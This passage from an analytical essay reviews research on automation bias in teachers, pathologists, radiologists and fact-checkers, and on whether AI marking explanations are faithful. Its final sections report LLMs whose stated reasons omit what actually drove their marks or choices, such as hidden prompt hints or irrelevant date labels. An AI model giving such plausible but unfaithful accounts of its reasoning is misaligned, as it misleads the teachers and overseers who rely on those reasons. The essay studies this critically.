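The study had no group who marked the same work without a suggestion, so the researchers could not establish that the suggested 5 was the reason for everything teachers left uncorrected.

Teachers might have missed the fair mark even without a suggested mark. Before the main task, they each marked a different exercise with no suggestion, and their marks had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. Marks that vary that much around the fair mark would produce an average gap of about 1.8 points without anchoring, which is as large as most of the gaps in the table. Part of the spread came from the exercises, which differed by subject, so the true gap without anchoring is probably smaller, though unlikely to be zero.

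Teachers may also have had their own reasons for avoiding a 2. Some wrote in the survey that they consider illness, learning difficulties or family circumstances when they mark. Others may give partial credit for an answer that the list counts as incorrect. A teacher who awards a 4 for such reasons is not deferring to anyone, but the 4 still counts as a failure to correct in the fairness gap.

Goulas and colleagues say that teachers anchored strongly on the suggested mark. They cite clusters of teachers at the "benchmark grade", but elsewhere in the paper that term means the fair mark, so a cluster there would show teachers correcting the error in full. Anchoring probably still played a part, but this experiment doesn't measure it.

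The comparison between labels still holds, because teachers saw the same work and the same mark under both, and the labels were assigned at random. But we can't tell from it whether the AI label made teachers more deferential than they would otherwise have been, or the colleague label made them less so.

### Finding the error was the easy part

Teachers could work out the fair mark by counting the correct answers on the list, so four out of five meant 8 out of 10. They didn't have to interpret a rubric or decide whether a clumsy sentence showed understanding. Goulas and colleagues made the task easy on purpose, so that any difference between the labels would reflect reluctance to overrule the mark. They acknowledge that this differs from real marking, where the right answer is uncertain and teachers are tired or short of time.

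The experiment therefore measures teachers' willingness to change a mark more than their ability to notice that it is wrong. In one respect this makes the result more troubling, since teachers left marks far from the correct ones even with the answer in front of them. If they only partly correct obvious errors, they would probably do worse with a subtler one, such as an essay that deserves 68 and got 62.

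I would not push that inference too far, because the stakes were also unusually low.

The researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey, and no real student could lose marks. Teachers might take more care when marking a pupil they know, or less when marking their thirtieth script of the evening.

### What the researchers registered in advance

Researchers often publish their plans before an experiment so that readers can tell predictions from patterns noticed afterwards. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), the public plan for this experiment, describes a simpler study. The plan was for 600 teachers in two groups, one for each label, and the main outcome was how close teachers' marks came to the first grader's mark. It doesn't mention harsh and lenient errors or distance from a fair mark. A non-public part of the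 plan may contain more detail.

The change of outcome matters little within each version of the task, because any teacher's mark between 5 and 8 that is closer to the 5 is also further from the 8. Splitting the results by direction matters more. The AI label moved teachers' marks about 0.30 closer to the suggested mark in the harsh version and about 0.11 further away in the lenient version. The average is roughly 0.10 closer, which is too small to distinguish from chance, so on the comparison in the public entry the label would have made little or no difference. Varying the direction was a good idea, and the harsh result may well be real, but another team should repeat the study before schools base plans on it.

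### Which teachers deferred most

For harsh marks, the AI label had a statistically significant effect in some groups of teachers:

- Those under 51 had an average gap 0.46 larger under the AI label than under the colleague label.
- Those with a master's degree or doctorate had a gap 0.44 larger.
- Those who taught humanities had a gap 0.53 larger.
- Those who rated their own technological literacy highly had a gap 0.49 larger.

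The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those who rated their own technological literacy lower. The researchers found no significant effect for lenient marks in any group.

An effect that is significant among younger teachers but not among older ones doesn't show that the two groups differ. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the intervals overlap for some comparisons, including age. The split by technological literacy is also less informative than it sounds, because many teachers in the lower group probably thought themselves quite capable. The median self-rating was 4 on a scale from −5 to +5.

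Monash Business School's account states without the caution that younger, more qualified and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The subgroup figures don't support that, because they compare the colleague and AI labels within each group, not one group with another. Suppose younger teachers had an average gap of 1.0 under the colleague label and 1.5 under the AI label, while older teachers had 1.8 under both. The label would affect only the younger teachers, but they would still correct harsh AI marks better than the older teachers would.

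### Did teachers think the AI was more competent?

After entering their marks, teachers rated whoever had given the 5 on ability, intent, fairness, responsibility and how well they understood the reasons for the mark. Goulas and colleagues used these ratings in a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the label's effect on harsh marks passed through each perception. They concluded that perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because teachers who rated a grader highly on one quality tended to rate it highly on the others, so the calculations count some of the same influence more than once.

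They suggest that teachers left the harsh AI's mark alone because they saw the AI as more competent than a harsh colleague. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's, whether the marks were harsh or lenient. Megalokonomou repeated this in an interview with Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, and called the contrast between what teachers said and what they did the most surprising finding.

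Both statements can't support the same explanation. In a mediation analysis,

indirect effect = (effect of the label on the rating) × (change in the gap for each extra point of rating)

For ability, the indirect effect was +0.22. If the AI label lowered the ability rating by one point, the second term would have to be −0.22, which means that teachers who thought more highly of the grader corrected its mark *more*. The explanation that teachers defer to a grader because it seems competent therefore works only if they rated the AI above the colleague.

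Goulas and colleagues report that the gap in perceived ability between the AI and the colleague was smaller for harsh marks than for lenient ones, and suggest that harshness made the grader look competent. But the AI was still rated below the colleague for harsh marks, and its ratings were about the same whether it was harsh or lenient, while the colleague's changed. Strictness therefore seems to have lowered the colleague's ratings rather than raised the AI's.

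That suggests another explanation. Teachers may have been unusually ready to overrule a colleague who had treated a student unfairly, and less bothered by the same unfairness from a machine. The experiment doesn't test this, though adding a group with no suggested mark would help to do so. The timing of the ratings is also a problem, because a teacher who has just kept a 5 has some reason to rate its source as capable. Goulas and colleagues themselves call the mediation results suggestive.

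The interview's broader point holds despite these problems. These teachers were somewhat sceptical of AI marking. On scales from −5 to +5, they averaged −1.0 for willingness to let AI grade and −1.3 for whether it was ethically acceptable. Yet they did not correct harsh marks from an AI any more than those from a colleague.

### What teachers report from their own classrooms

Teachers in real classrooms also say that they distrust automated marks. In the Washington state pilot, Tian and colleagues heard from an engineering teacher that the tool "took points off for things not in the rubric". Another engineering teacher compared it to a new teaching assistant whose first pass is useful but who doesn't make the final decision. Of the 13 teachers who completed the survey, 18% called the feedback incorrect or misleading, and a further 24% called it vague or unhelpful. (The percentages give each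 teacher equal weight, however many classes they reported on.)

These accounts show that teachers catch some errors, but teachers can't report the errors they missed. The errors they described were mostly easy to see, such as a mark on the wrong scale or a deduction for something outside the rubric. The platform's logs recorded submissions, resubmissions and whether teachers returned feedback through the platform. Tian and colleagues don't report how often teachers changed a mark or how often a mark needed changing.

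A mathematics teacher in the pilot said that the tool saved time only when its comments matched what the teacher would have written: "Otherwise I have to re-do it anyway." Teachers who redo the work probably catch more errors than teachers who skim, but they also have the least reason to keep using the software. The pilot's volunteers met researchers every week to discuss the tool, so they may have checked its output more carefully than most teachers would.

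Students also did some of the checking. Some asked their English teacher about low scores that came with positive comments. Students have much more reason to query a mark that is too low than one that is too high. If they often query marks, some harsh errors that teachers leave in place will be found later, but most lenient errors, which the Greek teachers corrected least, will remain.

### Trials that could fill the gaps

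The same researchers have registered further trials that address several of these weaknesses. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, planned to have about 1,500 teachers mark several short pieces of work with no AI suggestion, a suggested mark, or a suggested mark and a brief explanation. Some suggestions would be right and others wrong. This trial could measure both sensitivity and specificity, and the group without suggestions would show how far teachers stray from the fair mark unaided.

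In *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) designed a study closer to ordinary marking, in which 3,000 teachers would each mark one student's real handwritten answers. A third would work without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with a specially trained assistant. The assistant would give fair guidance to half of the teachers in its group and systematically harsh guidance to the other half. The names on the scripts would also vary, to test whether AI support changes any bias in how teachers mark different students.

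Comparing the harsh assistant with no AI would show how far harsh guidance pulls marks down, which the first experiment couldn't show. The trial has no lenient assistant, so it can't test whether teachers resist lenient guidance better. Teachers would also choose how much to consult the assistant, so a small effect might only mean that they ignored it. The trial was due to end on 10 July 2026, but its registry entry dates from January and contains no results.

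*Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) planned to give 300 teachers three weeks of training in checking AI output and then measure how much they relied on AI marks of varying strictness. Its registry entry has no results either. One group of researchers designed all of these trials, and several use short online exercises like the original, so even if their results agree, independent studies of teachers marking their own students' work would still be needed.

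## Why do trained professionals accept wrong automated scores?

The Greek teachers who saw an AI label left about half of a harsh error in place even though they had a list of the correct answers, so failing to notice the error can't be the whole explanation. Researchers have looked for other causes in tasks where correct answers are easier to establish than in marking. Two experiments tested medical specialists, who examined tissue images and chest X-rays. Two more tested members of the public, who checked company figures and factual statements. The specialists are more like teachers, but the experiments with the public had far more participants and isolated some of the causes better.

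### The pull of a number on the screen

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) studied anchoring in 28 pathology specialists. Each specialist estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. After a two-week break, they estimated the same images again, this time with a real AI system's estimates on the screen. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

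Because every specialist had already given an unaided estimate, the researchers could see how far each answer moved. In their statistical model, the final answer was close to an average of the two earlier numbers:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

The model predicts that if the AI estimate for an image had been 20 points higher, the specialist's final answer would have been about 9 points higher.

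That much movement is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who receives an independent estimate as good as their own should give it about half the weight, and the research that Rosbach and colleagues cite suggests that people usually give advice only about 30%. The specialists gave the AI estimate a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own but, worryingly, still gave it 0.30 when it was further away.

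Even a small shift towards the AI's estimate can matter near a boundary. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 assessments (7%), a specialist who had been on the right side of 25% followed the AI to the wrong side. In 29 others, the AI's estimate brought a specialist from the wrong side to the right one. The average error fell from about 14 points to 12 with AI, but the switches across the boundary did not correct more errors than they introduced. An automated score could likewise move a teacher's mark across the boundary for a pass or a First.

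The 7% is a share of all the assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often the AI misled specialists when it could have. If, for example, the AI was wrong and the specialist had originally been right in 150 assessments, the specialists would have switched to the AI's wrong answer in 25% of those cases.

However, some of the 38 switches would probably have happened without AI. Nobody repeated the task unaided, and a pathologist who says 27% one week may well say 23% two weeks later. The lack of an unaided repeat also affects the weights. The AI worked from the same images as the specialists, so looking at an image again could move their answers towards the AI's estimate even if they never saw that estimate.

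### Time pressure, experience and confidence

Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, specialists gave more weight to the AI estimate (0.48 instead of 0.41) and less to their own first estimate (0.50 instead of 0.57). In a separate test, the increase in a related measure of reliance was statistically significant.

However, rushed specialists did not switch from right to wrong more often, with 19 such cases under the countdown and 19 without it. The final answers in the rushed cases were further from the truth (28 points off on average, against 19), and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe. But a rough calculation that treats the cases as independent suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. I trust the shift in weights more than this gap.

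Even that shift may have been reasonable. Without AI, the countdown raised the specialists' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points, so their own judgement deserved a little less weight when they were rushed. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because they have too many cases, not because each case is timed. Teachers, too, are usually short of time because they have too much to mark.

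More experienced specialists relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI estimate) to 1 (adopting it), reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, a difference of 0.18 between those with under 5 years and those with over 15. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so we can't conclude much about beginners from this experiment.

Specialists who had been more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, but those who were more confident in their answers with the AI's estimate on the screen relied on it more, by 0.08 for each point on a five-point scale. In the second case, reliance may have caused the confidence, since adopting the AI's estimate and then seeing the two numbers agree could make anyone feel sure. If teachers react the same way, their confidence in a mark they have just approved is weak evidence that it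 is right.

### The work of checking, and of changing an answer

Disagreeing with software usually takes more work than agreeing with it. A teacher can accept a mark with one click, but rejecting it means choosing another mark and perhaps rewriting the comments. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this extra work in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each one. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. All the workers had to say whether each figure was correct, and half also had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one.

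The extra typing made people reject fewer suggestions, as the researchers had predicted. People accepted more wrong figures but wrongly rejected fewer correct ones. In the terms used for teachers' overrides, sensitivity fell and specificity rose. Overall accuracy was 68% with the typing requirement and 66% without it, but a fuller analysis found no difference. The paper's abstract presents the requirement as harmful and mentions only the missed errors.

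Beck and colleagues measured performance on the last seven tables, four with wrong suggestions and three with right ones. Accuracy rose by two points while sensitivity fell, so specificity must have risen by about five points or more. The effort of acting on an objection therefore seems to have discouraged people from making doubtful objections as well as sound ones.

Typing a number is a cost of *correcting* an error, and a person pays it only after deciding that something is wrong. Finding the error is a separate job, and here the kind of error made an enormous difference:

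| What was wrong with the suggested figure | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Broke the written rules for which figures count | 31% |

Workers could find the first two kinds of error by comparing the suggestion with the table, but to find the third they had to understand and apply the rules. Misunderstanding also led workers to reject correct suggestions. On one table, only 21% of workers accepted a correct suggestion that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction.

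The crowdworkers spent as long on the answers they got wrong as on those they got right, about 55 seconds on average. This suggests that many of them looked and still didn't see the problem. Crowdworkers lack teachers' training in using a rubric, so the 31% figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate for teachers. But the order of difficulty matches that of the marking errors described earlier.

### When the software is usually right

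Beck and colleagues found that the accuracy of a system's first three suggestions made no meaningful difference to how workers handled the next seven. The first three were all right for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. The experiment tested, for early suggestions only, the common explanation that automation bias occurs because people stop checking once a system has earned their trust.

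This is good evidence that first impressions don't last, but not that people stay attentive over long periods. The opening run took the workers less than four minutes, and more than half of the later suggestions were wrong, so they had little reason to relax. A short experiment can't reproduce the situation of a teacher who has approved 200 sound marks in a row.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) provide better evidence on attention in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each statement appeared next to a calibrated probability that it was true, produced with GPT-4o. Participants could look things up, and they earned more for accurate answers. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 100% than when it was 50%.

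Some of that difference probably arose because the statements were easier. In a second stage with different participants, people who couldn't see the AI's probability also tended to do better on statements where the AI was confident. The second stage gives a cleaner comparison, because the researchers randomly chose whether to show the probability. Showing it modestly reduced checking. The average time per statement fell from 48 to 45 seconds, and the share of statements for which people reported using an outside source fell from 69% to 63%. The paper cites another study in which more precise AI predictions reduced effort by nearly 40%, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the task.

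Some of this behaviour is reasonable, because it makes sense to spend less time on a statement that is almost certainly true. But errors made with high confidence then get the least scrutiny, and automated markers make such errors too.

### Who answers for the mistake

Unclear responsibility is the least tested of the proposed causes. A teacher may assume that whoever bought the software made sure it worked, while the buyer assumes that the teacher will catch its errors, so each has a reason to check less. The Greek teachers' ratings of responsibility are weak evidence for this explanation, and none of the four experiments here varied who would be held responsible for an error.

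The closest evidence comes from studies that offered money for accuracy. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a £0.75 bonus if they ranked among the most accurate tenth, with no notable effect. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) offered some of their radiologists a chance of $120 for accuracy, which made no significant difference. Perhaps the participants were already trying. These results don't settle whether having to explain a wrong mark to a student's parents would have an effect, because that is a different incentive from a bonus.

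### Specialists who gave the AI too little weight

The radiology experiment is also the best evidence that professionals can rely on software too little. Its 227 radiologists estimated how likely chest X-rays from past patients were to show various abnormalities. Sometimes they saw only the X-ray, and sometimes they also saw an AI system's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared these estimates with a reference standard, the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

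By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, so most of them would have done better to copy it. Seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, although it did move their own probabilities 18% closer to the AI's. Because the researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists saw the predictions, this is stronger evidence that AI predictions influence professionals' judgements than the pathologists' weights are.

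The average effect was roughly zero because gains and losses cancelled out. AI predictions helped when they showed with high confidence that nothing was wrong, and did harm when they were in the uncertain middle range. They helped radiologists who had been unsure without them, and harmed the performance of those who had been confident, usually correctly, that there was no abnormality. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced the average error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the software lacked, but they combined it badly with the AI predictions.

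The fact-checkers had a similar problem. When they could see the AI's probability, they were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had always followed it (73.3%). They improved on the AI when its probability was 50%, getting 62% of those cases right. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky trace people's underuse of AI advice almost entirely to overconfidence in their own judgement. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. On this account, they gave about the right weight to the AI but too much to their own impressions. In the radiology experiment, the best-fitting model was one in which radiologists gave too little weight to the AI itself. In a school, evidence that the marking software is accurate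 might persuade a teacher who underrates it, but would do less to persuade one who overrates her own judgement.

### How the same person can rely too much and too little

These results look as if they contradict the evidence of automation bias, but a single person can easily make both mistakes.

A person can over-rely on an AI at one stage of a judgement and under-rely on it at a later one. Before reaching a view, the fact-checkers looked less carefully at statements on which the AI was confident. Once they had a view, they held to it too stubbornly when the AI's probability pointed the other way. A teacher might likewise skim an essay because the proposed mark looks plausible, form a hasty impression that the essay deserves more, and then trust that impression over a mark that was right.

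The second, subtler way is to count the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a teacher reads an answer and thinks it has a 20% chance of deserving a pass, or odds of 1 to 4. The software proposes a pass, which it does four times as often for answers that deserve one as for answers that don't. If this were entirely new evidence, the teacher should multiply the odds by four, which gives 1 to 1, or a 50% chance.

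But the software's proposal may reflect the same fluent opening that the teacher has already taken into account. The proposal then adds little, and the odds should rise by a factor of, say, 1.25. Suppose the teacher can't tell these situations apart and gives the software half the weight it would deserve if it were independent. In the researchers' model, half weight means taking the square root of the factor for independent software, so her odds double in both cases.

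| | Chance of a pass she should believe | Chance she does believe |
|---|---|---|
| The software noticed something she missed | 50% | 33% |
| The software mostly noticed what she had noticed | 24% | 33% |

She adjusts her judgement too little in the first case and too much in the second, although her attitude to the software is the same in both. The example is invented, but the same mechanism would explain how AI predictions could make radiologists less accurate even though they gave the predictions too little weight overall. Similarly, in marking, when clumsy wording misleads both the software and the teacher, the teacher may take their agreement as confirmation.

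### What carries over to marking

Seeing a number probably sways teachers' judgment too, as it did for specialists in two fields. The Greek teachers' results are compatible with this. How often teachers would accept wrong marks is less certain, because the conditions differ so much.

| Task | How often the software was wrong | Time per case | What the right answer rested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | Substantial errors on about half of the images | Ten seconds for half of the images, no limit for the rest | Expert-checked labels on individual cells |
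| Company figures | On 4 or 7 of the 10 tables | About 55 seconds | Experts applying written rules |
| Chest X-rays | No single rate, but more accurate than 78% of radiologists | 2.8 minutes | Average judgement of five specialists |
| Factual statements | 27% | 47 seconds | Evidence in Wikipedia |

**Errors are likely to be rarer in marking.** Even on four-mark questions, Uma and colleagues' system was wrong only about one time in six. When errors are rarer, teachers have more reason to stop looking for them, and scepticism is less likely to improve their accuracy. Beck and colleagues found that workers who were sceptical of AI missed fewer wrong suggestions but rejected more right ones. This made them more accurate overall because four of the seven suggestions were wrong.

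Scepticism about automated marks may not be an advantage for teachers. Suppose a sceptic overrides 75% of wrong marks and keeps 65% of right ones, while an enthusiast overrides 65% of wrong marks and keeps 75% of right ones. If about 60% of marks are wrong, as in Beck and colleagues' mix, the sceptic handles 71% of cases correctly and the enthusiast 69%. If only 10% are wrong, the sceptic handles 66% correctly and the enthusiast 74%.

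Better software also leaves people with less to add. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o as the fact-checker, even the best division of labour between people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than AI alone. They did not rerun the experiment with the newer model, and checking statements from Wikipedia is very different from marking essays.

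**Teachers rarely find out whether they were right.** A teacher who approves a wrong mark may never hear about it, and so has little chance to learn which of the software's marks to distrust. The fact-checkers gave their own impressions too much weight even though they saw the true answer after every statement.

**Checking an essay takes longer than checking a fact.** A fact-checker could often settle the matter with a quick search, but a teacher has to read the 2,000-word essay. The modest effects of a countdown or a little extra typing may therefore understate the effect of a proper check that takes ten minutes per script, with 30 scripts to mark. Teachers do have an advantage over the crowdworkers, who were learning unfamiliar rules as they went.

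**The right mark is partly a matter of judgement.** Marking is more like the radiology experiment, where the reference was a panel's opinion, than like counting tumour cells in a tissue image, which has a definite answer. When Agarwal and colleagues tried other reasonable ways of turning expert opinions into a yes or no, up to 11% of the answers changed. Essay marks leave even more room for judgement. A teacher who considers anything from 58 to 68 defensible can accept a proposed 59 without feeling that she has deferred to the software, even if she would have given the essay 66 without seeing the proposed mark.

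## Does an explanation show how the mark was actually reached?

A teacher checking a proposed mark of 59 has more information if the software also shows why it gave that mark. An explanation is anything shown with a mark to give the reasons for it. A faithful explanation reports what actually determined the mark. A merely plausible explanation fits the essay, the rubric and the mark, but the software would have given the same mark without any of the things it mentions. A teacher usually can't tell the two apart by reading them, so researchers have to test the software.

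### How software produces explanations

A scorer that uses measurable features can show how many marks each feature added or took away. The usual method is to calculate Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. In marking, they divide the difference between an essay's mark and the average mark among the features.

Suppose an invented scorer gives an average essay 5 out of 10 and gives one particular essay 8. That essay is long, has a rich vocabulary and contains many spelling mistakes. Length alone would add 2 marks and vocabulary alone would add 1, but together they add 4, because this scorer gives an extra mark to essays that have both. An essay with bad spelling always loses 1 mark. Length therefore gets credit for 2 marks if it is added before vocabulary and 3 if it is added after. The Shapley method averages each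 feature's credit over every possible order.

| Order in which features are added | Length | Vocabulary | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, vocabulary, spelling | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Length, spelling, vocabulary | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Vocabulary, length, spelling | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| Vocabulary, spelling, length | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| Spelling, length, vocabulary | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Spelling, vocabulary, length | +3 | +1 | −1 |
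| Average (Shapley value) | +2.5 | +1.5 | −1 |

The values add up to the mark (5 + 2.5 + 1.5 − 1 = 8). If they are faithful, the teacher learns that length did most to raise the mark. But Shapley values add up by design, so the sum is no evidence that the explanation is good. Feature names can also mislead, since a feature called "development of ideas" may really be a word count. Andrade-Lotero, Becker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation* that such features are proxies for writing skills and don't explain a mark on their own.

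With neural scorers, developers can apply the same method to words or sentences and highlight those that raised or lowered the mark. Other tools highlight the words with the largest attention weights, which are numbers inside the network that control how much each word contributes to later calculations. Faithful highlighting would show a teacher that a mark depended mostly on, say, the opening paragraph. However, *From Scoring to Explanations* (Bueno, Bühler and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers dispute whether attention weights show what mattered to the output. Teachers can also easily find a plausible reason for almost any highlighting. For example, "therefore" and "in conclusion" look like signs of a good argument whether or not they affected the mark.

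Marks per criterion would show a teacher which part of the rubric to look at again. If the software adds them up to get the total, they show how it reached the total, but not how it reached each mark. Instead of adding up the marks, an LLM that writes a total and four criterion marks in a single reply may base all five numbers on one overall estimate of quality.

When an LLM explains a mark by quoting the script, a teacher can confirm that the quotation is there. If the quotation reflects how the LLM reached the mark, it would also show which passage earned or lost the mark. But most essays contain one sentence that would support a 59 and another that would support a 66, and an LLM can quote whichever fits the mark it gave.

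Reasons that an LLM writes after giving a mark can't have influenced that mark, because the LLM produces its reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before. The essay scorer in *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) deliberately gives the mark first, and it was trained on reasons that another LLM wrote after being told the mark. The paper reports that the scorer's reasons were more coherent, and justified the mark more accurately, than when the reasons came first. That is to be expected of reasons written to fit a mark, and it doesn't mean they show how the mark was reached.

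Reasons that come before the mark can at least affect it. *LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes an LLM grader prompted to write out reasoning steps before the grade. Even then, the LLM might have given the same grade whatever the steps were. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which LLMs relied on hints in the prompt to reach an answer but left the hints out of their reasoning.

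### Changing the script to see whether the mark moves

The basic test of faithfulness is to change whatever the explanation cites and have the software mark the work again. If a sentence earned the mark, removing it should lower the mark.

Here is an invented example. A three-mark question asks why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room. A student writes: "Both spoons are the same temperature. Metal takes heat from your hand faster than wood. This is thermal conductivity." The software gives 3 out of 3, with the reason that the student understands that metal draws heat from the hand faster. A researcher then has it mark altered copies:

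| Change to the answer | Mark |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Remove the cited sentence about heat leaving the hand | 3 |
| Make the cited sentence false ("Metal takes heat from your hand slower than wood") | 3 |
| Remove the first sentence, which the reason doesn't mention | 3 |
| Remove "This is thermal conductivity" | 1 |

The mark depends on a technical term that is missing from the stated reason. A teacher who read only the original would have found nothing wrong, because the mark is right and the cited sentence is in the answer, is correct and deserves credit. The fault would lower the mark of a later student who explained the physics in plain words, and raise the mark of one who put the term next to nonsense.

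If an essay makes a point twice, removing one mention may leave the mark unchanged even though the point earned it. Removing a sentence can also lower the mark because the essay now reads badly. Researchers therefore compare the effect of removing a sentence with the effect of removing other text of the same length. They also need to repeat the marking, since some LLMs don't always give the same essay the same mark.

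Researchers can also alter scripts to learn what affects a system's marks, even when there is no explanation to test. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), duplicating text generally lowered the marks from one LLM-based system, although it had inflated marks from older kinds of software. Spelling errors made little difference until they affected more than 30% of characters, and simpler vocabulary hardly mattered. If that system explained a low mark by pointing to a few misspellings, the explanation would probably be unfaithful.

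Bueno and colleagues used removal to compare Shapley values with evidence chosen by LLMs. Their texts were transcripts of mathematics lessons, not students' work, and the task was to rate the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7. They calculated each sentence's Shapley values using eight neural scorers trained on expert ratings. They also asked nine LLMs to rate the lessons and, in a separate prompt, to list the ten most influential sentences. On average, a Shapley list and an LLM's list for the same transcript shared only one or two sentences.

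The researchers then removed the listed sentences one at a time and had the same model rate what was left. After all ten removals, the average change was at most 0.33 points for any trained scorer and 0.39 for any LLM. The average across models was about 0.18 for the trained scorers and 0.17 for the LLMs. These are net changes, so sentences that raised a rating and sentences that lowered it partly cancel out. Removing random sentences of similar length from six of the models' transcripts changed the average rating by less than 0.1.

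On these figures, each method did about equally well on its own kind of model. Bueno and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Shapley values are more faithful than LLMs' choices, largely because removing the sentences that LLMs had chosen changed the trained scorers' ratings much less than removing the Shapley ones did. That shows that an LLM is bad at explaining a different scorer's ratings, but not how well it explains its own.

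The trained scorers also left little to explain, because the best of them was wrong by 0.96 points on average, the same error as giving every lesson the median rating, so I would not choose between the two methods on this evidence. The small size of the changes still matters to teachers, because ten highlighted sentences can look like the whole basis for a rating but account for very little of it.

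### Whether criterion marks are really separate

Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked inside 25 LLMs to see whether the criteria in a rubric had separate effects on the mark. They started with 26 good answers from an English test for college students in Taiwan. Another LLM made copies of every answer, each worse on one criterion, such as grammar or vocabulary. Two trained raters correctly identified the weakened criterion in every copy.

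An LLM's internal numbers differ between reading an original essay and reading its spoiled copy. Averaging this difference over the copies with bad grammar gives a "grammar direction". Adding this direction to the model's internal numbers while it marked an essay in effect made the grammar seem better without changing the text. If the criteria were separate, an essay with spoiled grammar should have gained most from the grammar direction.

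The choice of direction made little difference. Adding the matching direction raised the mark by only 0.007 points more than adding a mismatched one, or about 2% of the effect. In the quarter of cases with the most reliable directions, the advantage was still only 8%. The direction for spelling and punctuation was the strongest, even for essays with other faults.

This is a reason to doubt criterion marks from LLMs, but it doesn't prove them wrong. The researchers measured a single overall mark, so they can't say whether a separate grammar mark would respond to grammar alone. They also used fairly small models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and most of the models agreed only modestly with human raters. The result was much the same for the seven models that agreed best with the raters.

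Developers can avoid the problem by designing the software to score each component of the writing separately. Huang and colleagues describe how the Duolingo English Test divides writing into components and lets an LLM's rating affect only the component it belongs to. A breakdown by component then accurately shows how the total was reached, even if nobody knows how the LLM arrived at its rating.

Andrade-Lotero and colleagues, most of whom work for Pearson, tried a finer breakdown. Four experts marked 225 pieces of writing by middle-school students, with two experts for each piece. They scored two broad traits, one of which was purpose and organisation, and four narrower "subtraits" of each, such as the introduction and the conclusion. The trait marks correlated at 0.72 and 0.77 with the averages of their subtrait marks.

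Both correlations are between human marks and other human marks, so they don't show how any automated mark was reached. The subtraits account for roughly half to 60% of the variation in the trait marks, although an expert's overall impression of a piece may have affected both the subtrait and trait marks.

The researchers then had GPT-4o mini mark the subtraits and quote its evidence. Its agreement with the human marks ranged from a QWK of 0.28 to 0.49, compared with 0.38 to 0.68 between the experts. It also tended to quote too much, such as whole sentences where an expert highlighted individual linking words. When a piece had no conclusion and the expert highlighted nothing, the model selected all the text, which would tell a teacher very little. The researchers do not report testing whether removing the quoted passages changed the marks, so even the well-chosen quotations may not have determined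 them.

### What written reasons leave out

A written reason can be true and still omit what decided the mark. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs choose the better of two texts and give a short reason. Each text carried an irrelevant label, such as a date or a description of the author, and the researchers swapped the labels to see whether the choice changed.

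When GPT-4o compared two answers to factual questions, it chose the first 30 percentage points more often if that answer was labelled 2025 and the other 1950 than if the labels were reversed. None of its reasons mentioned the date. When Claude 3 Haiku judged creative writing, the difference was 71 points, and its reasons didn't mention the date either. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B mentioned the date in about half of their reasons for the factual questions, but the labels influenced their choices about as much as GPT-4o's. They almost never mentioned the date when judging creative writing.

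These models are old, and choosing between two texts differs from marking one against a rubric. The prompt also asked for concise reasons, which may explain some of the omissions. But if the date changed the choice, even a one-line reason should have mentioned it. In a school, the irrelevant information might be a student's name or previous mark. If that information lowered an essay's mark, the written reason might be weak structure instead, and a teacher who checked for weak structure would often find some.

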